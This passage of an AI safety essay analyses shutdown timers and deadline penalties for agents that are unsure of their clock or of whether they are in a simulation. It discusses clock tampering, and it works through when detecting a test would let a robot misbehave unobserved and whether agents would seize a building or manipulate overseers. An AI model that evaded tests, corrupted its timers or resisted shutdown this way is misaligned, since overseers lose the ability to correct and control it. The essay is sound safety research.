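Several commenters thought uncertainty about the time would undo all this. One wrote that a time-bounded agent with any such uncertainty will carry on in case its clock is wrong. Another worried that an agent told to work for a day would never be completely sure the day had passed.

They are right about an agent whose reward merely ends at the deadline. Suppose the robot earns 1 unit for each minute of folding before true noon and nothing afterwards, and its clock now reads 12:05. If it has credence 0.01 that the clock is fast and noon is still ahead, another minute of folding has an expected reward of 0.01, while switching off earns nothing, so it folds. This is the over-verification argument with doubt about the clock instead of the paperclip, and a penalty for running limits it in the same way.

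How late the robot runs then depends on the kind of doubt it has. If the clock's error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 seconds, and the robot loses 0.001 units for each minute it runs, it stops about a minute and a half after the clock reads noon. Cutting the loss to a millionth of a unit a minute delays the stop by less than another minute. But suppose the robot also has credence 0.001 that its clock is a week fast. That doubt doesn't shrink as the minutes pass. If the robot loses 0.0005 units a minute, it has reason to go on folding for a week, or until other evidence of the date turns up.

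*Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model of a related choice. In the model, someone watches noisy evidence about whether a reward is good and can accept or reject it before a random deadline, like an employer assessing a job candidate who won't stay available for ever. Rejecting early is never beneficial in this model, apart from degenerate cases such as a reward that is certain to be bad. The employer loses nothing by watching longer, because they can still reject the candidate at the end.

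The shutdown timer reverses the effect of doubt because the penalty for running late is large. If the laundry robot thinks the true deadline is equally likely to fall anywhere between clock readings of 9 and 11 minutes, each minute after 9 adds a 50% risk of a 100-unit penalty. The expected loss is 50 units, while the robot can gain at most 1. It therefore stops just before its clock reads 9, and the commenters' conclusion is backwards for this robot.

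Nor does the proof need a perfect clock. It needs a plan that is certain to be off in time, and an agent that is sure the deadline hasn't passed yet always has one, namely shutting down immediately. If the agent starts with credence $\varepsilon$ that it is already too late, even that plan has a chance $\varepsilon$ of incurring the penalty. Running through the same inequality gives

$$q\le\varepsilon+\frac{1}{C},$$

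so a little doubt about the clock weakens the guarantee by the same small amount. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the laundry robot's chance of overrunning is at most 11% instead of 10%.

An agent that has probably missed its deadline is harder to predict, because its behavior depends on how long the penalty period lasts. The original proposal allows a period of one step or more, and the proof works either way. With a single step, the agent loses 100 if it is running at the deadline and nothing for running afterwards, so once it believes the deadline has passed, the penalty gives it no reason to stop. If it instead loses 100 for every minute it runs late, believing that it is late gives it a strong reason to switch off immediately. A long penalty period is therefore the better choice for anyone who expects clocks to fail.

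### The time machine

One commenter raised a stranger version of the same objection. The agent might assign some positive probability to later building a time machine, going back and improving its score. Once its time was up, it would try to invent one, however poor its chances.

The proposal's author replied that the agent could gain at most $\tau(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ by improving its past work, and that the penalty for still running is $C$ times as large. For the laundry robot, even a time machine that was certain to work would bring in at most 10 units, against a penalty of 100. The author also pointed out that every reinforcement-learning algorithm they had heard of implicitly assumes that past reward is fixed. The author was less sure about a trained system that had developed goals of its own, but would still bet that it wouldn't treat the past as changeable.

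The reply about size is convincing for an agent that is deciding before the deadline whether to stay on. It doesn't help if the reward simply ends at noon, because the agent then loses nothing by searching for a time machine, and any chance of success will justify the search. It also fails for an agent that has already received a single penalty. That agent has nothing more to lose, and if it believes that it can change the past, it might hope to recover the 100 as well. For such agents, only the reply about algorithms remains. That reply is probably strong enough for present systems, but it describes how people build learning algorithms and doesn't follow from the mathematics of the timer.

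### What an exact time check is worth

An agent that doubts its clock has a reason to check another one only if the result could change what it does. If the folding robot loses nothing by running late, it will keep folding whatever a second clock shows, so the formula for the value of information gives checking a value of zero. Checking becomes useful if the robot has to plan, for example by choosing between a five-minute job and a fifteen-minute job, because the better choice may depend on whether fifteen minutes remain.

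Under the shutdown timer, by contrast, checking the time can be quite valuable. The robot that stops at 9 earns about 9 units. If it knew exactly when the deadline was, it could work until then, and on average its clock would read 10 at that point. An exact time check is therefore worth about 1 unit, or a minute of folding, so the robot gains from checking only if the check takes less than about a minute.

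Less precise checks are worth less, and each one adds less than the one before, as with repeated checks on a finished task. If the robot learns from each check which half of the remaining window contains the deadline, the first check lets it work until 9.5 on average, a gain of 0.5. The second adds 0.25, and so on.

This example is unusually simple because the window has sharp edges. Suppose instead that the clock reading at the deadline follows a bell curve centered on 10, with a standard deviation of half a minute. No reading is now completely safe, but the robot still works until the risk of overrunning is growing by one percentage point a minute, which happens at a reading of about 8.5. An exact check would be worth roughly 1.6 units. If the designer raises $C$ from 10 to 1,000, the robot stops at about 7.9 and the check is worth about 2.2. So with a harsher penalty, the robot does less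 work but is more likely to stop in time, and it has more reason to check its clock.

An agent may doubt what time it is now, or when the deadline falls. Spohn (2017), in *The Epistemology and Auto-Epistemology of Temporal Self-Location and Forgetfulness*, separates these formally by representing each possibility as a pair $\langle t,w\rangle$, where $t$ is the present time and $w$ is a whole world with its events in order. One can move $t$ five minutes later, or keep $t$ fixed and shift every event in $w$. For a robot that only cares how long it has left, a present five minutes later is equivalent to a deadline five minutes earlier. But different evidence settles the two doubts. Checking another clock won't help an agent that has misread the deadline, because it needs to look at its instructions again.

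This equivalence means that work on uncertain deadlines also applies to uncertain clocks. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a study of how programs should use limited computing time, defines a stochastic deadline as a fixed deadline whose time the agent knows only as a probability distribution. It distinguishes agents that get no warning from those that receive a "herald", an observation that the deadline is near. An agent that responds to the herald immediately meets the deadline. If it deliberates further, it may reach a better decision but risks being late.

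A herald can replace a clock if it is dependable enough. Suppose an alarm sounds thirty seconds before the laundry robot's deadline, which leaves ample time to shut down. The robot would earn about 9.5 units on average by waiting for the alarm, half a unit more than by stopping at 9. But if the alarm fails, the robot is still waiting at the deadline and loses 100. Waiting without testing the alarm therefore beats stopping at 9 only if the alarm fails less than about once in 200 times. A robot that is unsure of its alarm has reason to test it in advance.

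### Correcting a clock and corrupting one

So far the deadline has been set in true time, and the clock has only given the robot information about that time. A designer could instead set the deadline in clock readings, so that the reward system applies the penalty when the robot's clock reaches 10. The robot then has no doubt about the deadline, but it may have a reason to alter the clock. If it can stop the clock at 5 by spending a minute on it, it gives up 1 unit and can then earn 1 unit a minute for as long as it runs, because the clock never reaches 10.

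The timer's author argued that an optimal agent wouldn't corrupt its clock, because it judges any change to itself by its present utility function. Suppose it considers setting its clock back five minutes. It can foresee that its later self would trust the clock, work past the true deadline and incur the penalty. That outcome is terrible by its present utility function, so it leaves the clock alone. The same reasoning gives it a motive to correct a clock that is already wrong.

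This argument is sound as long as the agent's clock and the clock that determines the penalty are separate. The theory guarantees that by letting $t$ in $R_t$ be the true number of steps. A working system has to get $t$ from somewhere. In the learning algorithm that the proposal recommends, the agent estimates the value of each action from

$$Q(t,s,a)=R_t(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\max_{a'}Q(t+1,s',a'),$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a$ is an action, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. The time is an input alongside the state. If a single counter supplies that input and also triggers the penalty, and the agent can write to the counter, the deadline has become a deadline in clock readings whatever the designer intended. A commenter in another online discussion reduced the problem of time limits to finding a way of measuring time that the agent can't hack before the time is up. A sensible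 precaution would be to keep the official count on equipment that the agent can read but not change.

The distinction resembles the one between a robot that values coffee and a robot that values an image of coffee on its camera. An observer may find it hard to tell which kind of robot it is, because the log shows a changed clock in both cases. The direction of the change doesn't settle the question either, because a genuine correction sometimes sets the clock back and gives the robot more time. The observer has to compare the new reading with a clock that the robot couldn't change.

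### Keeping time without a clock

An agent with no reliable clock still has a rough sense of how long it has been running, and it can look around for signs of the time. A 2003 puzzle by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius shows how odd the resulting beliefs can be. A prisoner sits in a lit cell without a clock. Someone has tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, the light will go off at midnight, and if tails, the light will stay on all night. At six in the evening the prisoner's credence in heads is one half.

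By 11:30 the light is still on, as it would be in either case. But the prisoner has lost track of the time. Say that his inner sense of time alone would give him credence 0.3 that midnight has passed. If it has, the light rules out heads. His credence in heads should therefore be

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.7}{0.5\times 0.7+0.5}\approx 0.41.$$

The light is also evidence that midnight has not passed, since he would be in the dark if it had passed and the coin had landed heads. His credence that midnight has passed drops from 0.3 to about 0.18.

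The case troubled philosophers because the prisoner could foresee all this at six o'clock. He knows that at 11:30 he will think heads less likely than he does now, although nothing will have happened to count against heads. This violates Reflection, Bas van Fraassen's principle that your present credence should equal the average of the credences you expect to have later. Skyrms needed the same principle, as a condition of trust, to show that uncertain evidence is worth having.

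Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2004), in *Stopping to Reflect*, replied that Reflection isn't mandatory for a rational agent in such cases because "later", as they set the problem up, isn't a stopping time for the agent. This mathematical term means a moment that an agent can recognise when it comes, using the information it has by then. "When my clock reads 11:30" is a stopping time for anyone who can see the clock, but true 11:30 isn't one for the prisoner, who still has some credence at that moment that it is a different time.

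A variant by John Collins makes the difference visible. The prisoner now has two clocks that run perfectly but are an hour apart, and he gives each an even chance of being right. When they read 11:30 and 12:30, the light goes off only if the coin landed heads and the later clock is right, which has a probability of one quarter. In that case his credence in heads becomes 1. Otherwise the light stays on and his credence falls to one third. The average is

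$$\tfrac14\times 1+\tfrac34\times\tfrac13=\tfrac12,$$

exactly as Reflection requires, because he can recognise the moment when the clocks show those readings. At true 11:30 the average is different. If the earlier clock is right, the clocks read 11:30 and 12:30 and he has credence one third in heads. If the later clock is right, they read 10:30 and 11:30 and he still has credence one half. The average is 5/12.

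Like the prisoner, a robot told to stop at true noon has to go by a sign it can recognise, such as a clock reading or the sound of the lunch bell. With the shutdown timer, the robot chooses the sign itself and is penalised for a bad choice. When it works out the value of a later time check, it should plan for a moment it will recognise, because averaging over what it expects to believe at true 11:30 may give the wrong answer.

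A small doubt about the time has only a small effect on what the agent should believe. If the prisoner had credence of only 0.01 that midnight had passed, his credence in heads would be about 0.497. Briggs (2009) argues more generally, in *Distorted Reflection*, that an agent should obey Reflection only if she is certain that she will update correctly on true evidence, but that an agent who is close to certain should come close to obeying it. *person moments make sense of anthropics*, a forum post, claims that none of Arntzenius's cases requires an agent to change its beliefs except by conditionalizing on evidence. Spohn, however, thinks that an inner sense of time needs its own rules and proposes two.

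An agent that forgets can be even less sure what time it is. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, as Spohn describes it, a woman goes to sleep on Sunday and a fair coin determines when she will wake. If it lands heads, she wakes only on Monday. If it lands tails, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. Some philosophers, including Spohn, think that on waking she should give a probability of one third to each of the three possible awakenings. Others think her credence in heads should stay at one half, which leaves one quarter for Tuesday if the two tails awakenings are equally likely.

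A robot in Sleeping Beauty's place has a deadline on Monday night and a penalty of 100 units for every minute it runs late. When it wakes, its credence that it is already overdue is a third if thirders are right and a quarter if halfers are. A minute of work earns at most 1 unit and carries an expected penalty of 33 or 25, so the robot switches itself off in either case. Checking a calendar first could help it a good deal, because if it is Monday, the robot has a whole day to work. But people have to keep the calendar up to date, and checking it may not help if the robot wakes in a windowless test room where someone has set the date by hand.

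## What does the agent do if it may be in a simulation?

Someone who can set a calendar by hand could also simulate the whole room. Engineers often test software agents in simulations, and a robot that knows the world only through a stream of data may be unable to tell a simulated office from a real one. Suppose the coffee robot suspects, just before it switches itself off, that it is in a simulation. This suspicion gives it a reason to investigate only if it would act differently on learning that it was right.

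### What would the robot do differently?

If the robot is in a simulation, the coffee it made isn't real. This doubt is different from the worry about false memories, because the robot may correctly remember every step of a job that it did in a simulated office. If its goal is about the cup in front of it, real or simulated, then a simulated cup is enough and it can stop. If its goal is about the real office, a simulated cup doesn't count, but stopping is usually still as good as anything else it could do, because it can only move simulated objects. The doubt matters only if the robot could get something done outside the simulation, for instance by sending a message to a person who could make coffee. If it has credence 0.2 that it is in a simulation, and would then have a 1% chance of getting such a message out, trying adds at most 0.002 to its chance of success.

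If the robot is in a simulation, its clock may reach noon before or after real noon. A simulation that runs a thousand times as fast as the outside world gets from nine to noon in about 11 seconds, which leaves the robot nearly 125 simulated days before real noon. An agent calculating pi could use that time, because its digits are as correct inside a simulation as outside, but more simulated cups are no use to someone who wants real coffee. If the pi agent's reward ends at real noon, even a small credence in a fast simulation gives it a reason to carry on, just as the folding robot had a reason to carry on if it had even a small credence that its clock was a week fast. In a slow simulation, real noon comes before simulated noon, so under a shutdown timer with a large penalty, even a small credence that real noon has already passed gives the robot a reason to stop.

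Finally, shutting down may end only a simulated copy while a real robot keeps running. Even if the goal is for the real robot to be off, this possibility again changes what the copy should do only if the copy can affect the world outside the simulation. Otherwise, staying on wouldn't help it turn off the real robot. And if both run the same program on the same evidence, without any randomness, they make the same choice, so a copy that presses its switch can expect the real robot to press its own.

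### How likely is it?

In his 2003 simulation argument, Bostrom concluded that at least one of three claims is true: almost no civilisations like ours survive long enough to be able to run huge numbers of detailed simulations of their ancestors; almost none that could run them do; or we are almost certainly in one. If the first two claims are false, simulated people with experiences like ours vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. To get from numbers to credences, Bostrom needs the premise that if there are $N$ simulated people for each real one, and nothing in your experience shows which you are, your credence that you are simulated should be $N/(N+1)$.

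The numbers are highly speculative for people but can be ordinary for a robot. If its makers run 99 simulated mornings for every real one, and it knows this, the same step gives it a credence of 0.99 that this morning is simulated. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) also point out in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* that a person who found out they were in a simulation would have to rethink nearly everything, including who built it and why, whereas an AI agent could know all about the laboratory and its simulations and still be unsure which run it is in.

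An agent's belief about whether it is in a simulation is a self-locating belief, a belief about who, where or when one is. Spohn's pairs of a world and a time already allow for doubt about when. The philosopher Adam Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), adds the person one might be, so that each possibility is a triple of a world, a person and a time. In his story, Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon when he receives a message from a group that never lies. The group has made a duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of his base, and will torture the duplicate unless the duplicate surrenders. Elga holds that Dr. Evil should give equal credence to being himself and being the duplicate, and should therefore surrender.

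Elga's argument uses a man called Al, whom researchers duplicate in his sleep. They also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, which makes no difference to the duplication. Let $a$ be the credence that the waking man should give to being Al. Suppose he now learns that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate. His credence in heads becomes

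$$\frac{0.1\,a}{0.1\,a+0.9\,(1-a)},$$

which equals 10% only if $a$ is one half. Elga argues that it should be 10%. Imagine that the researchers let only one of the two wake, Al after heads and the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes is in exactly this position, and Elga thinks he has learned nothing about the coin, since somebody was going to wake up feeling like Al in any case. If the man who woke were instead 90% sure, before considering the coin, that he was Al, he would have to think that a coin with a 10% chance of heads had an even chance of having landed heads.

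A critic can reply that this begs the question. Given the rest of the set-up, the claim that the credence in heads stays at 10% is equivalent to the claim that $a$ is one half, so anyone who thinks Al should trust his memories will reject both. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects that such principles confuse risk, where the probabilities are known, with uncertainty, where they aren't, and that they tend to produce incoherent results in some paradoxical cases. *Against Self-Location* (2024) rejects the inference that, because I can be certain I am not simulated if no one with my experiences is, I should be nearly certain if very few are. My certainty in the first case can rest on the impersonal fact that simulated beings can't have experiences like mine, which doesn't tell me how to divide my credence once some of them can.

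Even if Elga is right, his principle applies only to individuals in the same world, such as Dr. Evil and his duplicate. It doesn't require you to take seriously a different world in which you are a brain in a vat, and Elga calls the stronger principle that would require this absurd. A robot with no evidence that anyone simulates robots can therefore give very little credence to the idea that it is in a simulation. One that has read about its makers' 99 simulated mornings can't dismiss the idea so easily. Elga was also uneasy that, on his view, Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with brains in the same state as his, each facing torture if it surrendered. Dr. Evil's enemies could then have responded with still more brains.

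### A simulation with no flaws

Suppose a simulation gives the robot exactly the same evidence as reality would, whatever the robot does. Then every possible result $E$ of every check is as probable in the simulation as in the real office, and by Bayes' theorem

$$P(\text{sim}\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid \text{sim})\,P(\text{sim})}{P(E)}=P(\text{sim}).$$

If checking whether the office is real can't change the robot's credence, the action that was best before the check is still best after it. The check then has no value, and any resources the robot spends on it are wasted. Cromwell's rule doesn't strengthen the case for checking here. It means the robot always has some doubt, but over-verification also requires a check whose result would tend to be different if the doubt were justified.

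The possibility can still affect what the robot does. Suppose it values having coffee on whatever desk is in front of it, and could lock the door to stop anyone from clearing the cup away. In a real office, locking the door raises its chance of success by 0.1. In a simulated one, testers who object to locked doors delete the cup, which lowers the robot's utility by 1. If the robot has credence $s$ that it is in a simulation, locking the door is worth $0.1(1-s)-s$, which is positive only if $s$ is below 1/11. If $s$ is 0.2, the robot leaves the door open, although it will never find out whether anyone was testing it.

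Kovarik and his co-authors base a game on this effect. Two AI agents meet once in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Before they choose, a device shows them a simulation of their own meeting, in which the simulated agents first watch a simulation too, and so on. Each attempt to add a layer has, say, a 1% chance of failing, so the chain always ends. Only the choices of the outermost pair count. An agent that has just watched a chain of simulations has credence $0.99^n\times 0.01$ that it is $n$ layers down, and so only 1% that it is real ($n=0$).

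Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1 and a lone defector gets 5. Both agents plan to cooperate unless they have seen the other defect in a simulation. An agent that defects gains if it is real, but otherwise the agents in the layer above see it and defect, as do all those above them. Its expected payoff is $0.01\times 5+0.99\times 1=1.04$, compared with 3 for cooperating, so it cooperates. (Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, as are some quite unfair arrangements.)

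This fails without the nesting. If the simulated agents have no device of their own, any agent that sees a simulation knows that it isn't simulated itself, and it defects. The simulation is then flawed in the relevant sense, because the screen is evidence that the agent is real.

*Algorithmic idealism* (2024) argues that if a simulation runs without any intervention from outside, it is equally correct to regard the agent as living in a standalone world. Being in a simulation makes a difference only if something outside affects the simulated world. In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that if no facts about the world could tell us about the simulation, he ranks it number 4,385 on his list of worries. That seems sensible if the simulators leave you alone. The robot with the door has more reason to worry, because its testers may delete the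 cup without ever giving it evidence that they exist.

### Could an agent tell?

Kovarik and colleagues argue that an AI agent can't necessarily tell a simulation from the real world. The same computer can run the agent in both cases, and the agent perceives its surroundings only as a stream of bits, which whoever controls the stream can in principle make identical. They therefore give little weight, for AI agents, to the objection that an agent could always tell, perhaps because a simulated mind wouldn't be conscious. They don't try to settle the question for people. Many simple agents already go through tests that they can't tell from real use, although most never consider the question.

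Doing this in practice can be much harder. In an easy case, Alice and Bob each submit a program that decides how much they will donate to a charity, and a trusted third party, Cecile, runs the programs against each other. Each program receives a list of numbers and returns a number. If Cecile's computer has no security holes, neither program can find out whether its current run decides the real donation. But if the programs had to pay from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build a convincing copy of the bank, including everything a program might look up there. Kovarik and colleagues expect the difficulty to increase sharply as the agent has more contact with the world, and to depend on how hard the agent tries to find out whether it is in a simulation.

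An office robot has a great deal of contact with the world, so it may well be able to catch a cheap simulation out. Return to the robot that would like to lock the door but has credence 0.2 that it is being tested. A check reveals a simulation with probability $d$ and never gives a false alarm. If the check comes out clean, locking becomes worthwhile provided that

$$0.8\times 0.1>0.2\,(1-d),$$

or in other words provided that $d$ is above 0.6. A check that catches nine simulations in ten is worth 0.06 to this robot, and one that catches half of them is worth nothing. The robot gains only from the clean result, which lets it do something that it wouldn't dare do under test. That is an awkward reason for curiosity from the designer's point of view, and it matters for models that suspect they are being tested.

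The philosopher Ned Markosian has argued that all our evidence favors a real external world. *A Puzzle about Further Facts* (2018) reports his example of evidence against it, which is a major glitch in the simulated surroundings. The absence of glitches is good evidence against a careless simulator but very little against a careful one. Repeating a check with the same instrument therefore soon adds little, as when the robot keeps looking at a cup through one faulty camera.

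Checking may also be dangerous. The philosopher Preston Greene warns in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2020) that experiments to find out whether we live in an ancestor simulation could lead the simulators to shut it down, because people who learned the answer might stop behaving as the simulators' ancestors did. Simulators who anticipated this could instead rig the experiment to give a reassuring result, in which case the check would provide no information. Otherwise, a robot that values its simulated coffee has to weigh the benefit of knowing against the risk of ending the simulation.

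### An agent that shuts down when it detects outsiders

So far, the agent has wanted to detect whether it is in a simulation. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a design in which the agent cares only about a virtual world and has a reason to stop when anything outside interferes. In *How the virtual AI controls itself* (2015), he writes that such an agent should turn down outside help, whether as a change to the virtual world or as extra resources.

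The agent works inside a virtual world $W$ and is itself part of it. $W$ runs in turns according to fixed rules that the agent knows. The agent also considers an alternative, $W'$, which is like $W$ except that random changes sometimes occur. Interference from our world would look like such changes to an agent that knows only $W$. In an earlier version, *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds*, the random changes are flipped bits, and the agent treats unexplained new abilities of its own as evidence that these flips occur. One suggested use is to search a library of possible drugs for ones that bind to a protein in the model. People would look at the best thousand suggestions and test them in reality.

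The aim is to make the agent stop once its credence in $W'$ is high enough. Let $T$ be the turn on which it shuts down. On each turn before that it earns a reward $r_t$ between $a$ and 1, where $a$ is positive, and it gets a bonus $R'$ for shutting down if $W'$ is true. A reward that comes one turn later counts for $\gamma$ times as much, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The total is

$$\sum_{t<T}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^T I_{W'}R',$$

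where $I_{W'}$ is 1 if $W'$ is true and 0 if it isn't. Write $f(p)=(1-p)/p$ for the odds against a claim with probability $p$. Armstrong's theorem is that for any two thresholds $q<p$ that satisfy

$$\frac{f(p)}{f(q)}<1-\gamma,$$

the designer can choose $a$ and $R'$ so that the agent always shuts down when its credence in $W'$ is above $p$ and never does so while it is below $q$.

The proof puts two limits on the bonus. Suppose the agent's credence in $W'$ is $p$. Shutting down now is worth $pR'$. The best that waiting could bring is a perfect answer on the next turn, after which the agent shuts down if $W'$ is true and otherwise works for ever at full reward. That is worth $p\gamma R'+(1-p)/(1-\gamma)$. Shutting down now is better if

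$$R'>\frac{f(p)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Now suppose the credence is $q$. The worst that carrying on could bring is the minimum reward for ever and no further evidence, worth $(1-q)a/(1-\gamma)$. This beats the $qR'$ from shutting down if

$$R'<\frac{a\,f(q)}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the condition in the theorem holds, some bonus meets both limits as long as $a$ is close enough to 1.

If $\gamma=0.9$ and $q=0.5$, then $f(q)=1$, so $f(p)$ must be below 0.1 and $p$ above 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The designer can guarantee that the agent keeps working while it thinks interference less likely than not, and that it stops once it is more than about 91% sure of interference, but can't bring these two thresholds closer together at this discount rate. The gap can be narrower if the agent discounts more steeply. With $\gamma=0.5$, $p$ need only be above 2/3. A corollary also narrows the gap by requiring the credence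 to stay above $p$ or below $q$ for $n$ turns, which replaces $1-\gamma$ in the condition with $1-\gamma^n$. At $\gamma=0.9$, waiting ten turns lowers the upper threshold to about 0.61.

The proof makes a small mistake in both limits. The formula for the total includes a reward for each turn the agent runs, whether $W$ or $W'$ is true, but the limits leave out the reward for running in $W'$. With that reward included, an agent that waits one turn gets up to 1 more if $W'$ is true, and an agent that never stops gets at least $a/(1-\gamma)$ in either world. The limits then change as follows, with numerical values for $\gamma=0.9$, $q=0.5$, $p=0.92$ and $a=0.96$.

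| Reward earned in $W'$ | $R'$ must be above | $R'$ must be below | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | $\dfrac{f(p)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ | $\dfrac{a\,f(q)}{1-\gamma}$ | 8.7 to 9.6 |
| Counted | $\dfrac{1}{1-\gamma}+\dfrac{f(p)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ | $\dfrac{a\,(1+f(q))}{1-\gamma}$ | 18.7 to 19.2 |

As $a$ approaches 1, both limits rise by $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the condition for a gap between them is the same as before and the theorem still seems to hold. But if an engineer took $R'=9$ from the original limits and rewarded the agent by the formula as written, the agent would never shut down, because running forever would earn it at least 9.6 even if it were certain of $W'$. The engineer should either raise the bonus to about 19 or reward work only if $W$ is true.

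The theorem doesn't determine what the agent does between the two thresholds. Suppose the agent receives reward only in $W$, at 1 per turn, and that $R'$ is 9. If it expects no more evidence, it shuts down once its credence in $W'$ passes 10/19, or about 0.53. If it expects to learn for certain on the next turn which world it is in, it keeps working until its credence passes about 0.92. An agent with credence 0.7 may therefore shut down or keep working, depending on what it expects to learn.

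The agent also has reason to seek evidence about whether somebody is interfering. If its credence in interference is 0.7, it scores 6.3 by shutting down at once and 8.67 by waiting a turn for the answer. If its credence is 0.01 and it expects no further evidence, it keeps working and expects to score 9.9. An immediate, perfect test would raise this to 9.99, so even an agent that is nearly sure nobody is interfering gains about a tenth of a turn's reward from the test. By Good's theorem, the agent has no reason to avoid such evidence when gathering it sacrifices no reward. A design meant to keep an agent's attention inside a virtual world thus gives it a small incentive to look for signs of a world outside.

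*The alternate hypothesis for AIs in virtual worlds*, another post in the series, warns that an agent allowed to consider the true hypothesis, that people are affecting its world, may set out to test it, for example by leaving a tempting trap for them. The post therefore restricts $W'$ to random changes that the agent's own actions don't cause. This also removes any incentive for the agent to cause the changes itself. In the version with flipped bits, a world that runs correctly is worth at most 1 to the agent, but pressing the shutdown button in a corrupted one is worth 2, so an agent that thought it could cause the corruption would want to. The same goes for the agent with a bonus of 19, which could get only 10 by working in $W$ for ever. The agent that is rewarded only in $W$ doesn't have this incentive in the example, since its bonus of 9 is less than it would get from even the worst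 work.

The restriction requires the agent to give credence 0 to some hypotheses that could be true. For example, the agent's heavy calculations might strain the hardware and flip bits, but it could never learn that its own work was responsible. It would still notice the flips, and a single unmistakable one would take its credence in $W'$ to 1, so it would shut down with the wrong explanation. Subtler interference is harder to detect, and how quickly the agent detects it depends on how the designer describes $W'$. If one part of the virtual world has faulty memory, an agent that allows each bit its own error rate will detect the fault sooner than one that assumes a single rate for all bits.

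*Simpler, cruder, virtual world AIs* describes a cruder version with a deadline, in which people physically confine the agent until time $T$, then turn it off, and only then read its output. The agent cares only about what happens before $T$, so it has no reason to manipulate its readers. But if there is a small chance that it also values what happens later, it may put something manipulative in its output when doing so doesn't interfere with its goals before $T$. People also can't safely watch it work, because what they see might lead them to step in before $T$, which would give the agent a reason to influence them.

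### Goals with and without a ceiling

If an agent does value what happens to it in a simulation, simulators can influence it as the testers influenced the robot with the door. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, considers this as a means of control. If an agent believes that simulators will switch it off for misbehaving, it in effect believes in an off-switch that it can't block. Following Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Casper notes that the method works better for some goals than for others. An agent whose utility rises in proportion to the number of paperclips has an insatiable goal. Even if it is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, it may act as though it isn't, because so much is at stake if it is real. Suppose simulators will let it make a million paperclips if it behaves, while a real agent could make $10^{20}$ by taking over the world.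 Misbehaving then yields about $10^{17}$ paperclips on average, compared with a million for behaving.

In the coffee task, the robot can do no better than be certain that its cup is on the desk. Suppose its credence in this is 0.99, and it could raise that to 1 by seizing the building and guarding the cup. If it is in a simulation, its simulators will respond by taking the coffee away. Seizing the building is therefore worth $1-s$, where $s$ is again its credence that it is in a simulation, and leaving the building alone is worth 0.99. The robot should leave it alone if $s$ is above 0.01. Because the robot has so little to gain, even a small chance that it is in a simulation is enough to deter it, so Casper's reason for ignoring the simulation doesn't carry over to a bounded task.

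The possibility of being in a simulation can also limit checking. In the earlier example, where each check caught nine failures in ten and successive checks were worth 0.009, 0.0009 and 0.00009, the robot would stop after two checks if each one carried a 0.0005 chance of making the simulators discard the result. But this assumes that the simulators dislike checking. If the robot thinks they are just as likely to punish it for carelessness, the two risks cancel out and it checks as much as it would have without them. A designer therefore can't rely on simulators whose wishes are unknown to make the robot stop.

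The method fails altogether if the robot cares only about real coffee. Kovarik and colleagues make this objection to Elga's threat of torture, which would not influence an agent that cares only about the real world. Such a robot acts as if it were unsimulated, even though its task is bounded, because nothing in a simulation matters to it, not because the real stakes are enormous. Its makers could make simulations matter to it by using the simulated mornings to decide whether to put it to work, so that misbehaving in one would lose it the chance to make real coffee.

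Casper adds that the belief may not last. Suppose the robot starts with credence 0.5 that it has simulators, and thinks they would reveal themselves with probability 0.05 each day. After sixty days without a sign, its credence falls to about 0.04. A robot that will switch off at noon doesn't have time for its credence to fall this far. And if it expects its simulators to act only when it misbehaves, a morning of good behavior without a sign gives it no evidence against them.

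## Would the agent need to make sure that it has really been shut down?

Besides its doubts about its task, its clock and its surroundings, the agent may doubt that its off-switch works. This doubt matters most to an agent that badly wants to be off, and some researchers have proposed building agents with that as their main goal.

### Agents whose goal is to be off

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI system the single final goal of being shut down and then making that goal hard to reach. In one of their examples, designers worry that a system will learn to hack, so they lock its shutdown button in a safe with a cryptographic code and offer to open the safe once the system has done enough useful work. A system that can't hack has to do the work to get shut down, while one that learns to hack opens the safe and switches itself off. In another example,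 the designers put the shutdown instructions on a website, where a system that gets online without permission will find them. These designs have not yet been tested in experiments.

Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits of giving an AI system the goal of shutting itself down. Shutdown is much easier to define than something like human flourishing, and designers could train for it by rewarding the system whenever it presses its shutdown button. The goal also acts as a tripwire, because a system that acquires a dangerous ability would use it to shut itself down. Finally, they think such a system is unlikely to check excessively whether it has achieved its goal.

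The main objection comes from Soares and colleagues, who expected such an agent to manipulate people into shutting it down. Commenters on a draft of the proposal added that the quickest way to get shut down might be to do something terrible. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the design fails safely, since people can switch off a misbehaving system and build a better environment for the next one. They also suggest punishing misbehavior with a slow shutdown, in which people cut the system's computing power until it can do almost nothing, without yet turning it off. That seems a fair answer for their example of a system that draws disturbing pictures instead of cute animals, but it is much less reassuring if a system's first attempt to provoke a shutdown kills people.

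### Can an agent be wrong about being off?

Goldstein and Robinson use "entrenchment" for over-verification together with related hedges, such as making spare paperclips. They think shutdown differs from other goals in two ways. First, an agent that has shut down can't do anything more, whereas one that has made a thousand paperclips can still count them. Second, an agent can falsely believe that it has made the paperclips, but perhaps it can't falsely believe that it has ceased to exist. Descartes argued that any thinking being can be certain that it exists, so an agent that is still thinking can be certain that it isn't off.

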